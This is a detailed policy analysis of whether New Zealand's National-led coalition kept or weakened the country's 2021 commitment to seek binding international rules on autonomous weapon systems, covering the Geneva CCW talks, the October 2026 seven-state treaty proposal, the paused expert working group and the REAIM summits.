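# New Zealand's autonomous weapons policy under the National-led coalition, 2023 to 2026

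## The 2021 policy and the ministers responsible for it since 2023

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated by a person, can select and engage targets without further human action. New Zealand has had a national policy on these weapons since November 2021, when a Labour government decided to work for a treaty that would ban some of them and regulate the rest. A coalition replaced Labour on 27 November 2023: the centre-right National Party of Prime Minister Christopher Luxon, ACT, and New Zealand First, whose leader, Winston Peters, became foreign minister. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT) leads on the policy. According to MFAT's web page *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the government reaffirmed the 2021 position in 2024, but critics say New Zealand has pulled back in practice.

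### Autonomous weapons and the talks in Geneva

An AWS is a weapon that, once its operator switches it on, finds and attacks a target on its own. A drone whose pilot chooses a target by remote control and orders the shot is not an AWS, because a person makes the choice each time. Diplomats often add the word "lethal", but New Zealand leaves it out. MFAT's *New Zealand submission to the Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2024) explains that the laws of war do not formally use the term and that the concern is with any force, deadly or not. States have never agreed on a definition. New Zealand wants a flexible one that names no particular technology, so that it does not exclude weapons nobody has built yet.

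The laws of war, or international humanitarian law (IHL), already apply to every weapon. They require the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain. The New Zealand officials gave reasons to doubt that every AWS could meet these requirements. A combatant who surrenders or is wounded gains protection very quickly, and an AWS would have to detect the change. Weighing likely civilian deaths against a military objective takes judgement about the whole operation, which is hard to reduce to instructions for a machine. It is also unclear who would be responsible for an unlawful attack by an AWS.

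New Zealand therefore favours a two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, for instance because their users cannot predict or control them, and regulate all others. Its officials hold that some autonomous weapons may bring legitimate military benefits and that a blanket ban would not win broad support at present.

States have mostly discussed autonomous weapon systems (AWS) in Geneva, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) describes the convention's purpose as banning or restricting types of weapon that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention is a framework to which members add a protocol for each type of weapon, and it has five protocols so far. Government experts began to meet informally on AWS in 2014, according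 to Enemark's *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* to a British parliamentary committee. In 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which meets twice a year. The group can discuss and draft, but only the member states can adopt a protocol.

They decide by consensus. Any one of the convention's 128 members can block an agreement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. A state can do this without casting a veto, by objecting until the others drop the matter or rewrite the text to satisfy it.

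By the middle of the CCW's Review Conference of 16 to 21 November 2026, a large majority of members favoured binding rules. The international campaign Stop Killer Robots published its own count under the title *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written for the newsletter of an advocacy group that wants a treaty, describes how the draft changed on the last night. Under the text at around two in the morning, states would still negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three both had been removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal force remained undecided.

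Løvold is partisan, but news reports support the main point. In AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference president, Julien Thoni, confirmed that some countries had rejected "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", with two more years of talks to follow. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, likewise names Russia as the state that blocked formal negotiations.

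No New Zealand government can deliver a treaty through the CCW on its own, so the fair way to judge the coalition is by what New Zealand tried to do, not by whether a treaty existed by the end of 2026.

### What Cabinet decided in November 2021

The Cabinet External Relations and Security Committee, with Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern in the chair, settled the policy on 16 November 2021. In the minute, New Zealand Cabinet's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), the position runs over nine sub-paragraphs that partly overlap. They come down to five commitments against which one can check later conduct. New Zealand would:

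1. advocate for a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it, to set rules and limits on AWS;
2. pursue an express prohibition on AWS that are "not sufficiently predictable or controllable to meet legal or ethical requirements";
3. pursue controls on other AWS, so that humans keep sufficient control or oversight throughout the life of the weapon;
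4. support interim steps that bind nobody, such as guidelines, declarations or norms, without prejudice to binding rules later;
5. seek a leadership role in building a coalition of states, experts and civil society groups to work out the rules, inside the CCW and in any other credible forum.

Cabinet also agreed to support stronger weapons reviews, the legal checks states make on new weapons, and to stay open to other opportunities for progress. It wanted the CCW conference of December 2021 to give the GGE a "forward-leaning mandate", an aim that ended with the conference.

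All five commitments concern diplomacy, and none promises a result. Diplomats can honour the first three largely through speeches, votes and co-sponsorship. Coalition-building asks for more, since someone has to call the meetings, bring in the experts and persuade other capitals, and "leadership" is a matter of degree. A government that wanted to do less without changing its policy would most likely economise there. (MFAT set up a working group of officials and outside experts on AWS in 2022, and has since paused its meetings.)

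The 2021 policy also did not oppose military autonomy as such. The ministers noted that some AWS offer potential military benefits and that New Zealand's close military partners were pursuing them. They gave realising those benefits as one reason for wanting rules. When Phil Twyford, then minister for disarmament and arms control, announced the policy on 30 November, he called the prospect of machines deciding to kill "abhorrent". But he also said, according to RNZ's *Government keen to play lead role in banning and regulating killer robots* (2021), that the policy was consistent with New Zealand's defence interests, including interoperability with partner forces. An interest in military AI after 2023 therefore does not by itself breach the policy.

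Campaigners had pressed for a policy for eight years and welcomed this one. The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 11 non-governmental organisations, responded in *NZ Killer Robots Policy Welcome At Critical Juncture*. Its coordinator, Edwina Hughes, called the policy "a good basis to move forward", and the campaign also named two gaps.

One of the campaign's criticisms was that the policy did not ban systems that target people. Cabinet's prohibition depends on whether humans can predict and control a weapon well enough, and a weapon could pass that test and still target people. The campaign's central ethical point was that no machine should select a person for attack, however reliably it does so.

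The policy also left a gap in domestic law. Cabinet committed New Zealand to seek international rules but agreed to no national prohibition or regulation, and the minute contains no limit on what the country's forces may buy or use. The campaign argued that a treaty would take years even after negotiations began, whereas Parliament could legislate at once. It also worried that states keen on AWS would use interim steps to delay a treaty.

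Human Rights Watch, an international member of the same movement, also thought that domestic legislation had "serious merit" because it would strengthen the emerging norm and draw attention to the cause abroad. It recalled that New Zealand officials had been "in listening mode" for years while successive foreign ministers could not decide whether to support new law. It credited Twyford with driving the change through talks with allies, speeches at universities and meetings with experts and civil society. Public opinion helped. In a survey of 2,000 New Zealanders during the policy work, 72 percent opposed the use of AWS (81 percent of women and 62 percent of men).

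Human Rights Watch differed from Cabinet on where to negotiate. After eight years of inconclusive talks, it believed the CCW could no longer produce law on AWS. It preferred a separate treaty process, like those that produced the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, or else negotiations in the UN General Assembly. Cabinet's wording allowed for either option but did not commit New Zealand to one.

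The two gaps date from Labour's time in office. To the extent that the coalition has left them open, it has continued the policy it inherited. Criticism of New Zealand for having no domestic law on AWS therefore applies to the 2021 decision as much as to anything done since.

### Peters, McClay and the vacant disarmament post

Peters has held foreign affairs but not disarmament in the coalition, though he is commonly believed to hold both. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Ministerial List* (2024) lists him with Foreign Affairs and Racing, and shows no disarmament portfolio for any minister. He was minister for disarmament and arms control from 2 May 2018 to 6 November 2020, while he was also foreign minister in Ardern's first government. That term ended a year before Cabinet adopted the AWS policy.

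New Zealand created the disarmament post in June 1987, with the law that made the country nuclear-free. In 2020, MFAT believed that no other country had a separate disarmament portfolio. John Key's National-led government dropped the post in 2011 and moved the work into the foreign affairs portfolio, where it stayed until Peters took up the revived post in 2018. Luxon did as Key had done when he left the post empty in 2023, so his choice is little evidence of a view on AWS in particular. Labour had also already stopped giving the post to a separate minister. When Twyford left it in February 2023, it went to Nanaia Mahuta, then foreign minister, and for the last 16 days of the outgoing government to Grant Robertson.

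Responsibility for disarmament and arms control went to Todd McClay, the associate minister of foreign affairs. DPMC's *Schedule of Responsibilities Delegated to Associate Ministers and Parliamentary Under-Secretaries* (2024), dated 20 March, makes him responsible for "providing strategic leadership for disarmament and arms control issues". This includes chairing the Public Advisory Committee on Disarmament and Arms Control (PACDAC), the statutory body that advises the government on these issues. The 2026 *Schedule*, current as of 2 June, uses the same wording. In January 2024, when the government reconfirmed the AWS position, McClay was also minister for agriculture, forestry, trade, and hunting and fishing.

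Both schedules include the rule that "control of the portfolio always rests with the portfolio Minister". McClay had the lead on disarmament, but Peters kept control of the portfolio. Members of Parliament could put oral questions on disarmament directly to McClay, which is why the Cabinet Office publishes the list. Both men are therefore responsible for what happened to the AWS policy after 2023.

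### The election of November 2026

It is uncertain whether either man will keep these responsibilities. The preliminary count after the election of 7 November 2026 gave the coalition a majority of two seats, but special votes, which include those from overseas, removed it. In the final count of 27 November the coalition had 65 seats, one short of a majority, according to Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026). Inquisitr's *New Zealand PM Luxon's coalition falls a seat short of majority* (2026) reports that National won 40 of Parliament's 130 seats, ACT 13 and New Zealand First 12. The seven seats won by the centrist Opportunity Party would be enough to keep the coalition in power. Labour and its allies could not govern even with Opportunity's help. Luxon had repeatedly refused during the campaign to work with Opportunity, but within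 three days of the vote he was courting its leader, according to News Wire's *Luxon calls hour-long meeting with Opportunity leader Qiulae Wong very constructive* (2026).

Luxon has stayed on as caretaker prime minister. He said the talks would take "as long as it takes", and Wong did not rule out another election (Xinhua, *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock*, 2026). He and Wong met again on 29 November. Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, thought a government was unlikely before the new year, given that the 2023 talks took three weeks with one fewer party. The parties were still bargaining on 1 December, according to Chapman's *Untangling the spider’s web of coalition negotiations* (2026).

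The Geneva conference of November 2026 fell between polling day and the final count, so no new government was in place to give New Zealand's diplomats fresh instructions. The 2021 policy remains a Cabinet decision, so the next Cabinet can keep, amend or drop it without a vote in Parliament.

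## The case that the coalition kept the policy: statements, UN resolutions and the 2026 treaty proposal

Within about two months of taking office, the coalition had decided to keep Labour's policy on autonomous weapon systems (AWS). Its diplomats asked for binding rules throughout 2024, and in October 2026 New Zealand and six other states proposed that treaty negotiations begin the following year. The case that nothing changed rests on this record. Most of that case holds up, although the outgoing government deserves some of the credit and some of the steps required little of the coalition.

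### The reconfirmation of January 2024

In its May 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT) dates the reconfirmation of the policy to January 2024. MFAT credited the reconfirmation to "our new Government" in a statement early that year to the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the expert body in Geneva. MFAT's policy page says that Cabinet decided the position in 2021 but does not say who reconfirmed it in 2024.

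It is therefore uncertain whether the full Cabinet reconfirmed the policy, or whether Peters, McClay or both did so on the advice of officials. In October 2024, Harvey asked Peters for everything he held on the subject in an Official Information Act request titled *Killer Robots*. Peters's office released a redacted set of documents that December, with covering emails that do not describe the decision.

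A Cabinet decision would have committed ministers from ACT and New Zealand First as well as National, whereas a minister can approve a briefing in a few minutes. The policy would have continued without either, because the 2021 Cabinet decision stood until another Cabinet changed it. Still, the new government did not drop the treaty goal when it had an early and easy chance to.

### The strategy and the submission of 2024

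Officials also updated the country's disarmament strategy in early 2024. MFAT's *New Zealand Disarmament and Arms Control Strategy 2024-2026* restates the 2021 commitment to new "legally-binding measures" and lists progress on AWS last among its seven objectives. Under the strategy, nuclear disarmament is the top priority, and limited resources mean New Zealand must be deliberate about where it puts its effort. The strategy lists New Zealand's existing role as co-chair, with Malaysia, of the work on verification under the treaty banning nuclear weapons. For AWS, it lists only continued work with like-minded partners to "lay the foundation" for an agreement.

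The May 2024 submission sets out the position at greater length, under the heading "time to act". MFAT thought it almost certain that AWS would spread and that armed groups would eventually obtain them. It worried that governments with these weapons would use force more readily, and that biased data could lead to unlawful attacks. It also expected police in some countries to use them. The submission compares with the five commitments of 2021 as follows.

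| Commitment of November 2021 | Submission of May 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Advocate for a legally binding instrument | Supports "specific, binding, international rules and limits" |
| Prohibit AWS that humans cannot predict or control well enough | Seeks a "comprehensive and specific prohibition" on AWS that cannot comply with the laws of war |
| Control other AWS so that humans keep sufficient control or oversight | Same aim, adding that different degrees of autonomy may need different controls |
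| Support non-binding interim steps without prejudice to binding rules | Supports them as steps towards a binding instrument, or as practical tools for implementing it |
| Seek a leadership role in building a coalition | Mentions active engagement and attendance at other countries' events, but no leadership role |

The first four rows match closely. The submission's rejection of a blanket ban "at this time" also fits the 2021 policy. MFAT supports stronger weapons reviews, as Cabinet had, but says they are not enough because states have no common standard for them and no duty to share the results, and because a review may not reliably show how an autonomous weapon will behave on a given occasion. This puts MFAT at odds with opponents of a treaty, who argue that existing law is sufficient.

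The wording of the prohibition shifted slightly. Cabinet wanted to prohibit AWS that fell short of "legal or ethical requirements", so an ethical failing alone could be enough. The submission describes systems that cannot comply with the laws of war "and fail to meet relevant ethical requirements", which read literally requires both failings. This is probably loose drafting, because the next paragraph limits the expected legitimate military benefits to AWS that meet both ethical and legal requirements. But New Zealand's two statements to the GGE in 2024 define the prohibition by law alone. One adds that ethical concerns should be "duly reflected", and the other does not mention ethics in connection with the prohibition. The difference would matter for a weapon that complies with the laws of war but selects people as targets, which was the campaigners' main worry in 2021.

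MFAT was also cautious about timing. In October 2023 the Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had jointly called on states to launch treaty negotiations. The submission "takes note" of their call, a phrase diplomats use when they neither endorse nor reject something.

In the submission, New Zealand clearly offered less leadership than it had in 2021. It was "pleased to participate" in international and regional events on AWS and applauded their contributions. In its early 2024 statement to the GGE, it likewise acknowledged the "political leadership" of the countries holding such conferences, which did not include New Zealand.

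### Geneva statements and General Assembly resolutions

New Zealand's 2024 statements in Geneva are consistent with the submission. In the first, it said that voluntary initiatives have a role to play but "are not a substitute for new rules and limits on AWS". This carries some weight because New Zealand endorsed the US-led Political Declaration, a voluntary text on military AI, in the same months.

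Later in 2024 Jikita de Schot, a senior policy officer at the ministry, addressed the group's second session, as recorded in MFAT's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. De Schot stressed urgency and reminded delegates that their mandate was to finish "preferably before the end of 2025". By then New Zealand had also endorsed the chair's summary of Austria's April conference on AWS in Vienna.

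In November 2024 Lucy Duncan, New Zealand's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, told the annual meeting of the CCW's members that New Zealand had "again supported" Austria's resolution on AWS in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee (MFAT, *Meeting of High Contracting Parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, 2024). The resolution set up open informal consultations, which Duncan said complemented the GGE and provided momentum.

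The word "again" refers to 2023, when New Zealand co-sponsored resolution 78/241. That resolution stressed the urgency of the problem and asked the Secretary-General to gather states' views, which is why New Zealand wrote its submission. MFAT cites the co-sponsorship on its policy page and in its statements, but the coalition can take little credit for it. States co-sponsor these resolutions while they are before the First Committee. In 2024 the committee had finished with the AWS resolution by 13 November. If it kept a similar timetable in 2023, New Zealand signed on before the coalition took office on 27 November, and only the full Assembly's later vote took place under the new government.

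The coalition was in office when New Zealand gave its support in November 2024, but support is a weaker claim than co-sponsorship, since a state can support a resolution simply by voting for it. New Zealand's part in the resolutions of 2025 and 2026 is less clear, and a vote in favour would prove little by itself. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a resolution that Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, cites as evidence of broad support for controls on AI weapons. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) counts 130 states that have ever expressed support for a binding instrument, so at least 33 of the 163 voted yes without being on record as supporting a treaty.

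States went further by joining a series of joint statements in Geneva. From 2024 the GGE's Dutch chair had developed a "rolling text", a draft of elements for a possible instrument, and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the text was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. Two months later 44 states repeated this in a working paper, and 47 joined an updated statement at the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Automated Decision Research, which also counted individual statements, put the total at 76 states, including a majority of the CCW's members (70).

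It is uncertain whether New Zealand joined the 42 or the 47. This mattered less from October 2026, when New Zealand went further than either statement by helping to propose the negotiations themselves.

### The seven-state proposal of October 2026

The GGE's mandate ran out in 2026, so the CCW's Review Conference in November had to decide what, if anything, would follow. By mid-October Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally submitted a draft mandate for a new protocol, the convention's sixth. Under its terms, as described in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), an expert group open to all members would negotiate the rules in Geneva over three sessions in 2027, totalling 25 days. The group would then have to deliver a report containing the draft protocol to that year's annual CCW meeting.

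The proposal advanced the first of the 2021 commitments, a binding instrument, but named no specific prohibitions or restrictions. Negotiators were to build on the GGE's conclusions, above all the set of elements the group had agreed in September. Those elements were a weaker starting point than the rolling text. According to Løvold, American and Russian delegates had used the September session to delete or weaken widely supported provisions.

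The proposal is the government's best evidence that it kept the policy. In May 2024 New Zealand had only taken note of a call to launch negotiations, and now it was proposing them, with a deadline. It made the proposal about three weeks before the election, while the coalition was still governing with a majority. New Zealand was the only one of the seven states from outside Europe and Latin America. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, welcomed the group's "political will and leadership". Richard Lennane, a disarmament adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, was encouraged that states were preparing mandates to negotiate binding rules quickly.

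New Zealand was also opposing a close military partner, the United States. Observers already expected strong American opposition in October, and a US working paper of 4 November confirmed it. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Washington proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. Washington argued that the laws of war already cover AWS and that states can adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changes. It also argued that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the countries that ratified it, and that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians. In its 2024 submission, New Zealand accepts that some AWS may bring benefits but concludes that new law is needed.

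The proposal is somewhat weaker evidence that the coalition kept the policy because Russia and the United States were almost certain to block it, so the seven were unlikely to have to carry it out. But that applies to every treaty proposal made in the CCW, and a government that wanted to please Washington could have stayed off the list of sponsors, as most of the convention's members did.

It is harder to judge how much of the work New Zealand did. Automated Decision Research listed 26 countries that spoke five times or more at the GGE's March 2026 session. Of the seven, Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Panama are on the list, but Belgium and New Zealand are not. Speeches are a crude measure, since delegations also negotiate informally and work on drafts. But the count gives no reason to think that New Zealand was the driving force, so it makes more sense to credit the coalition with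 joining a small leading group than with building one.

### What the Review Conference adopted instead

On 23 October, before the conference opened, Elmer Schialer of Peru circulated a milder alternative to the seven-state timetable. Schialer, who was to chair the committee handling the issue, proposed a mandate for fifteen days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028. This allowed five more days of negotiation than the seven states wanted but scheduled the draft protocol a year later than they did. Schialer's version became the main basis for discussion. A clear majority backed it early in the week, according to Løvold, while a dozen states supported a one-year deadline like the one the seven had proposed.

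| Text | Work | Intended result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven states, October | 25 days in 2027 | Draft of a binding protocol in 2027 |
| Schialer, 23 October | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | Draft of a binding protocol by 2028 |
| United States, 4 November | Five more years of expert work | Non-binding instrument |
| Adopted, 21 November | Two years | An "instrument" whose legal force is undecided |

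Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on Monday 16 November. By Thursday evening every operative part of Schialer's text was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed. Some delegations wanted to "consider and formulate" instead of negotiating, and "instrument or instruments" had been added as an alternative to "protocol". Another heavily qualified sentence suggested that the result would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". If states had accepted that, they would have come close to the American view that the law needs little addition.

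On Friday the majority began to make concessions. Someone proposed a "framework protocol", but Løvold reports that nobody seemed to know what the term meant in a convention that is already a framework. The proposal became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then the same instrument without the presumption. The text had therefore lost its promise of a treaty before Russia's last objections removed the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

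Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. The United States wanted a non-binding result. The majority accepted what the last objectors would tolerate, because keeping its own text would have meant ending the week with no mandate. The mandate to "elaborate" an instrument also requires consensus, so either Russia or the United States can still block a binding protocol later.

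Opinions of the outcome differ widely. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a release in which the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called it "a significant step forward". ABC News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be seen as falling short, since the Secretary-General had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

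The result is mixed for New Zealand, which got a process with an end date but no commitment to a treaty and no mention of a ban. Julien Thoni, the conference president, told AFP that the talks should work out which weapons states can forbid under the laws of war and which they can only regulate. This is the two-tier approach, but it is Thoni's reading, and the agreed text no longer contains the phrase that would have supported it.

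It is hard to establish what New Zealand said during the week, since much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. ABC News names it only as one of the seven proposers, and neither AFP nor Løvold mentions it in reporting the outcome. The best evidence that New Zealand supported a treaty at the conference is therefore the proposal it took there.

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. New Zealand's policy allows this, because Cabinet wanted progress in the CCW or any other credible forum. In its 2024 submission, MFAT had already seen value in the General Assembly, where every state has a seat, whereas the CCW then had 126 members, most of them in the "Global North". New Zealand could take part in the two years of talks in Geneva and also help start a treaty process elsewhere, but helping to start one would take more diplomatic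 effort than adding its name to a proposal.

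## The case that New Zealand pulled back: expert advice, summits and ministers' attention

The coalition's critics mostly accept that the written policy survived, but they complain that New Zealand stopped putting much work into it. Tom Gregory, an Auckland University academic who had advised the government on autonomous weapons, made this criticism in July 2024. Toby Walsh, an Australian professor of artificial intelligence, and Phil Twyford, the former disarmament minister, did the same in March 2025. All three spoke well before New Zealand helped to propose treaty negotiations in October 2026, and it is unclear whether any has changed their mind since.

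### The working group of officials and experts

The 2021 policy left hard questions open, such as how much human control over a weapon is enough. Cabinet recognised "the value that a diverse, multi-disciplinary body could bring" to answering them, and in 2022 MFAT set up the AWS Working Group. As MFAT described it, the group brought together officials from the ministry, the Ministry of Defence, the Defence Force and the police with eight outside members chosen for their range of expertise. They were to meet online for four one-day sessions a year under an initial twelve-month mandate. MFAT chaired and organised the group, and the outside members received a modest daily payment.

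The group seems to have fallen behind this schedule early. By July 2024 it had existed for about two years, long enough for eight sessions, but RNZ's *Where does NZ stand on killer drones?* (2025) reports that it had held "just a few". It may have missed some of the others while Labour was in office. Gregory said members had heard nothing from the ministry for months before it emailed to say it had decided to "formally pause" the group.

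In its email, MFAT cited "resourcing constraints". According to RNZ's *Killer robot advisory group shut down at 'critical time'* (2024), Gregory doubted this because the payments were "tiny" and nobody had to travel. The ministry then admitted that the small honorariums were the group's only financial cost. Gregory also objected to the timing, because AI-equipped weapons were appearing on battlefields such as Ukraine's. New Zealand needed to decide, for example, whether its forces should serve alongside militaries that use autonomous weapons. Gregory knew of no other group that gave the government comparable expert advice.

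MFAT's admission weakens its explanation but does not refute it, because officials still had to spend time planning, chairing and following up the meetings. Even so, four days a year is not much for a subject on which MFAT had told the UN two months earlier that it was "time to act". The ministry's claim that the pause did not signal a change in its priorities is also hard to accept, since a ministry that is short of staff and stops one task to keep others going has decided which ones matter more.

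Todd McClay, the associate foreign minister responsible for disarmament, gave a different reason. He called the group "extremely helpful" and said MFAT had "temporarily paused" its meetings because international progress was slow. This is the weaker explanation. The group was meant to develop New Zealand's own position, which did not depend on the pace of talks in Geneva, and those talks had already been slow for years when Cabinet endorsed the idea. In 2024 the Geneva experts were also starting to draft elements of a possible treaty, when detailed advice would have been most useful.

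McClay's reasoning also implies that the group should have returned once the talks picked up. By September 2026 the Geneva experts had agreed a set of elements, and a month later New Zealand was proposing negotiations. In July 2026, two years after the email, MFAT still listed the group's meetings as "currently paused", and there has been no sign of a restart since.

The government can fairly say it broke no promise, because the group had already outlived its initial mandate. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade also told RNZ it was still open to hearing from the group's members. PACDAC, the advisory committee that McClay chairs, is another route for outside advice, but it covers all of disarmament, and it is unclear whether it has taken up autonomous weapons since the pause. In its early 2024 strategy, the ministry had committed the government to keep working with academia and civil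 society on disarmament.

The pause is the critics' best evidence that New Zealand pulled back, although it does not seem to have changed what the country asked for in Geneva. In 2021 Cabinet wanted to lead a coalition that included experts and civil society. The government already had a small version of this at home, which cost almost nothing, and let it lapse.

### New Zealand at the REAIM summits

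Walsh had the impression, from taking part in UN meetings and the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), that New Zealand was "less and less engaged with this problem". The summits produce voluntary texts on how armed forces should use AI, and Walsh sits on an international commission that grew out of them. He had urged New Zealand's diplomats to get their government to do more, and found it "surprising and disappointing" that it had not.

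His evidence came from the first two summits, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. New Zealand sent one person to the summits, while Australia sent about half a dozen. New Zealand endorsed neither summit's text, although its Five Eyes intelligence-sharing partners (Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States) endorsed both. It also had nobody on the commission.

Some of this evidence is weak. Australia has about five times New Zealand's population, so the two delegations were roughly in proportion. Walsh was the commission's only member from Oceania, so the lack of a New Zealander is unremarkable. More importantly, the summit in The Hague took place in February 2023, when Labour was in power, and Walsh was describing an impression formed "over the last decade". If he is right about a long decline, as he may well be, it began before the coalition and continued under both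 main parties.

The coalition did decide not to endorse the Seoul text, and that decision is harder to explain. The text created no legal obligations, more than 60 countries endorsed it, and Walsh said signing up was "not a great ask". The 2021 policy also favours such voluntary steps, as long as they do not hinder binding rules.

McClay replied that initiatives on military AI had multiplied, so the government was concentrating on the UN and on the voluntary, US-led Political Declaration. A small foreign ministry has to choose which meetings to attend, but endorsing a text takes much less work than sending someone to the summit that produces it, which New Zealand had already done. The government also found time to sign two general declarations on AI, one from the Bletchley Park summit (signed a year late, in 2024) and one from the Paris summit of February 2025, though the Paris meeting largely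 avoided military questions. The New Zealand Government's 2025 submission to the UN, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, listed having "engaged in the REAIM Summits" among the country's contributions but did not mention that the government had endorsed neither text.

The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45 endorsers. New Zealand is not among them, and it is unclear whether it sent anyone to the summit. Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom endorsed the text but the United States did not, so this time New Zealand was not the only Five Eyes country missing from the list.

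Overall, more countries also joined New Zealand in not signing. According to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report by Waldersee (2026) in Dawn, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed on the day. The declaration's 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and risk assessments. Several attendees told Waldersee that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint texts. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, doubted that there would be a fourth summit.

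New Zealand has therefore endorsed none of the three REAIM texts, but this is weak evidence of its views on a treaty. Of the seven states that proposed treaty negotiations in October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama endorsed the A Coruña text, while Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand did not. Some treaty supporters see little value in such texts. Stop Killer Robots (2026), for example, went to A Coruña to argue that "unenforceable guidelines" were not enough. McClay instead explained New Zealand's decision as a choice about where to concentrate effort, and one of the two places he named was another voluntary text.

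### Twyford, Walsh and the UN as a forum

Twyford, who had taken the 2021 policy to Cabinet, was Labour's disarmament spokesperson by March 2025 and had an obvious political interest in finding fault. He complained that the government was not doing enough to "push back" against the United States, China, India and Russia, which did not want rules on military AI. He saw no evidence that ministers were "making this a priority".

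Twyford and Walsh disagreed about where New Zealand should direct its efforts. Walsh thought the UN was ineffective because individual states could easily veto any move there. If Walsh is right, McClay's answer makes matters worse, since the government had chosen to concentrate on the forum least likely to produce anything. Twyford called the process "painfully slow" but still regarded the UN as the key place to start. Debates there could lead to a separate treaty that opponents could not veto, as happened with landmines in the 1990s.

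The Geneva conference in November 2026 had a weak outcome, which CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes to opposition from Israel as well as the United States and Russia. The result bore out Walsh's view of talks that run on consensus. It is also consistent with Twyford's plan, which assumes that the big powers will obstruct and that other states will eventually go ahead without them. The UN work is therefore worth most to a state that is prepared to do so, and New Zealand has not said whether it would.

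New Zealand's Geneva statements and its support for Austria's 2024 resolution at the UN gave McClay's answer some basis. Its 2025 submission on military AI was less substantial. The submission was eight short paragraphs long, and on future UN work New Zealand went no further than seeing "value in multilateral discussions". *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that UN members held their first meeting on military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. It is unclear what New Zealand contributed.

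A forum held in New York that September, during the General Assembly's high-level week, is stronger evidence. Its sponsors were Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico, the Philippines and four organisations, including the Red Cross. Ministers there called for treaty negotiations to start in November, according to *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, one of the sponsors. New Zealand was not a sponsor, although organising such an event is close to what Cabinet meant in 2021 by building a coalition.

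About three weeks later, New Zealand joined four of those six governments in proposing the negotiations. The proposal is a good answer to Twyford's complaint, because New Zealand was openly asking for something that the United States and Russia opposed. But it came 19 months after the complaint, and for most of that time New Zealand seems to have attended and spoken while other countries did the organising.

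### What Luxon, McClay and Peters have said

Ministers have said little in public about autonomous weapons, but they did consider the subject at least once. Officials briefed them in January 2024, the month the government reconfirmed its position, and warned that advances in AI had made these weapons potentially "much more mobile, versatile, capable and lethal", according to RNZ's *New Zealand continues to call for ban on war robots* (2024).

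Prime Minister Christopher Luxon raised military AI in March 2025 at the Raisina Dialogue, a large foreign policy conference in Delhi. He said that because armed forces were already using AI, the world would need "new norms" to ensure that they followed the laws of war and that humans remained responsible. This was consistent with the 2021 policy but less demanding. Norms are expectations about how states behave and need not be binding, and RNZ's report of the speech contains no call for a treaty or a prohibition. However, Luxon was talking about military AI in general, which covers much more than weapons, and he may have wanted to be polite to his hosts, who opposed negotiating binding rules on AWS.

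In the same speech Luxon warned repeatedly that rules were "giving way to power", and he counted the laws of war among the rules under threat. He did not say whether a small country should respond by working harder for new law or by expecting little from it. He stressed the benefits of AI as a whole and said that countries could not let the risks paralyse them.

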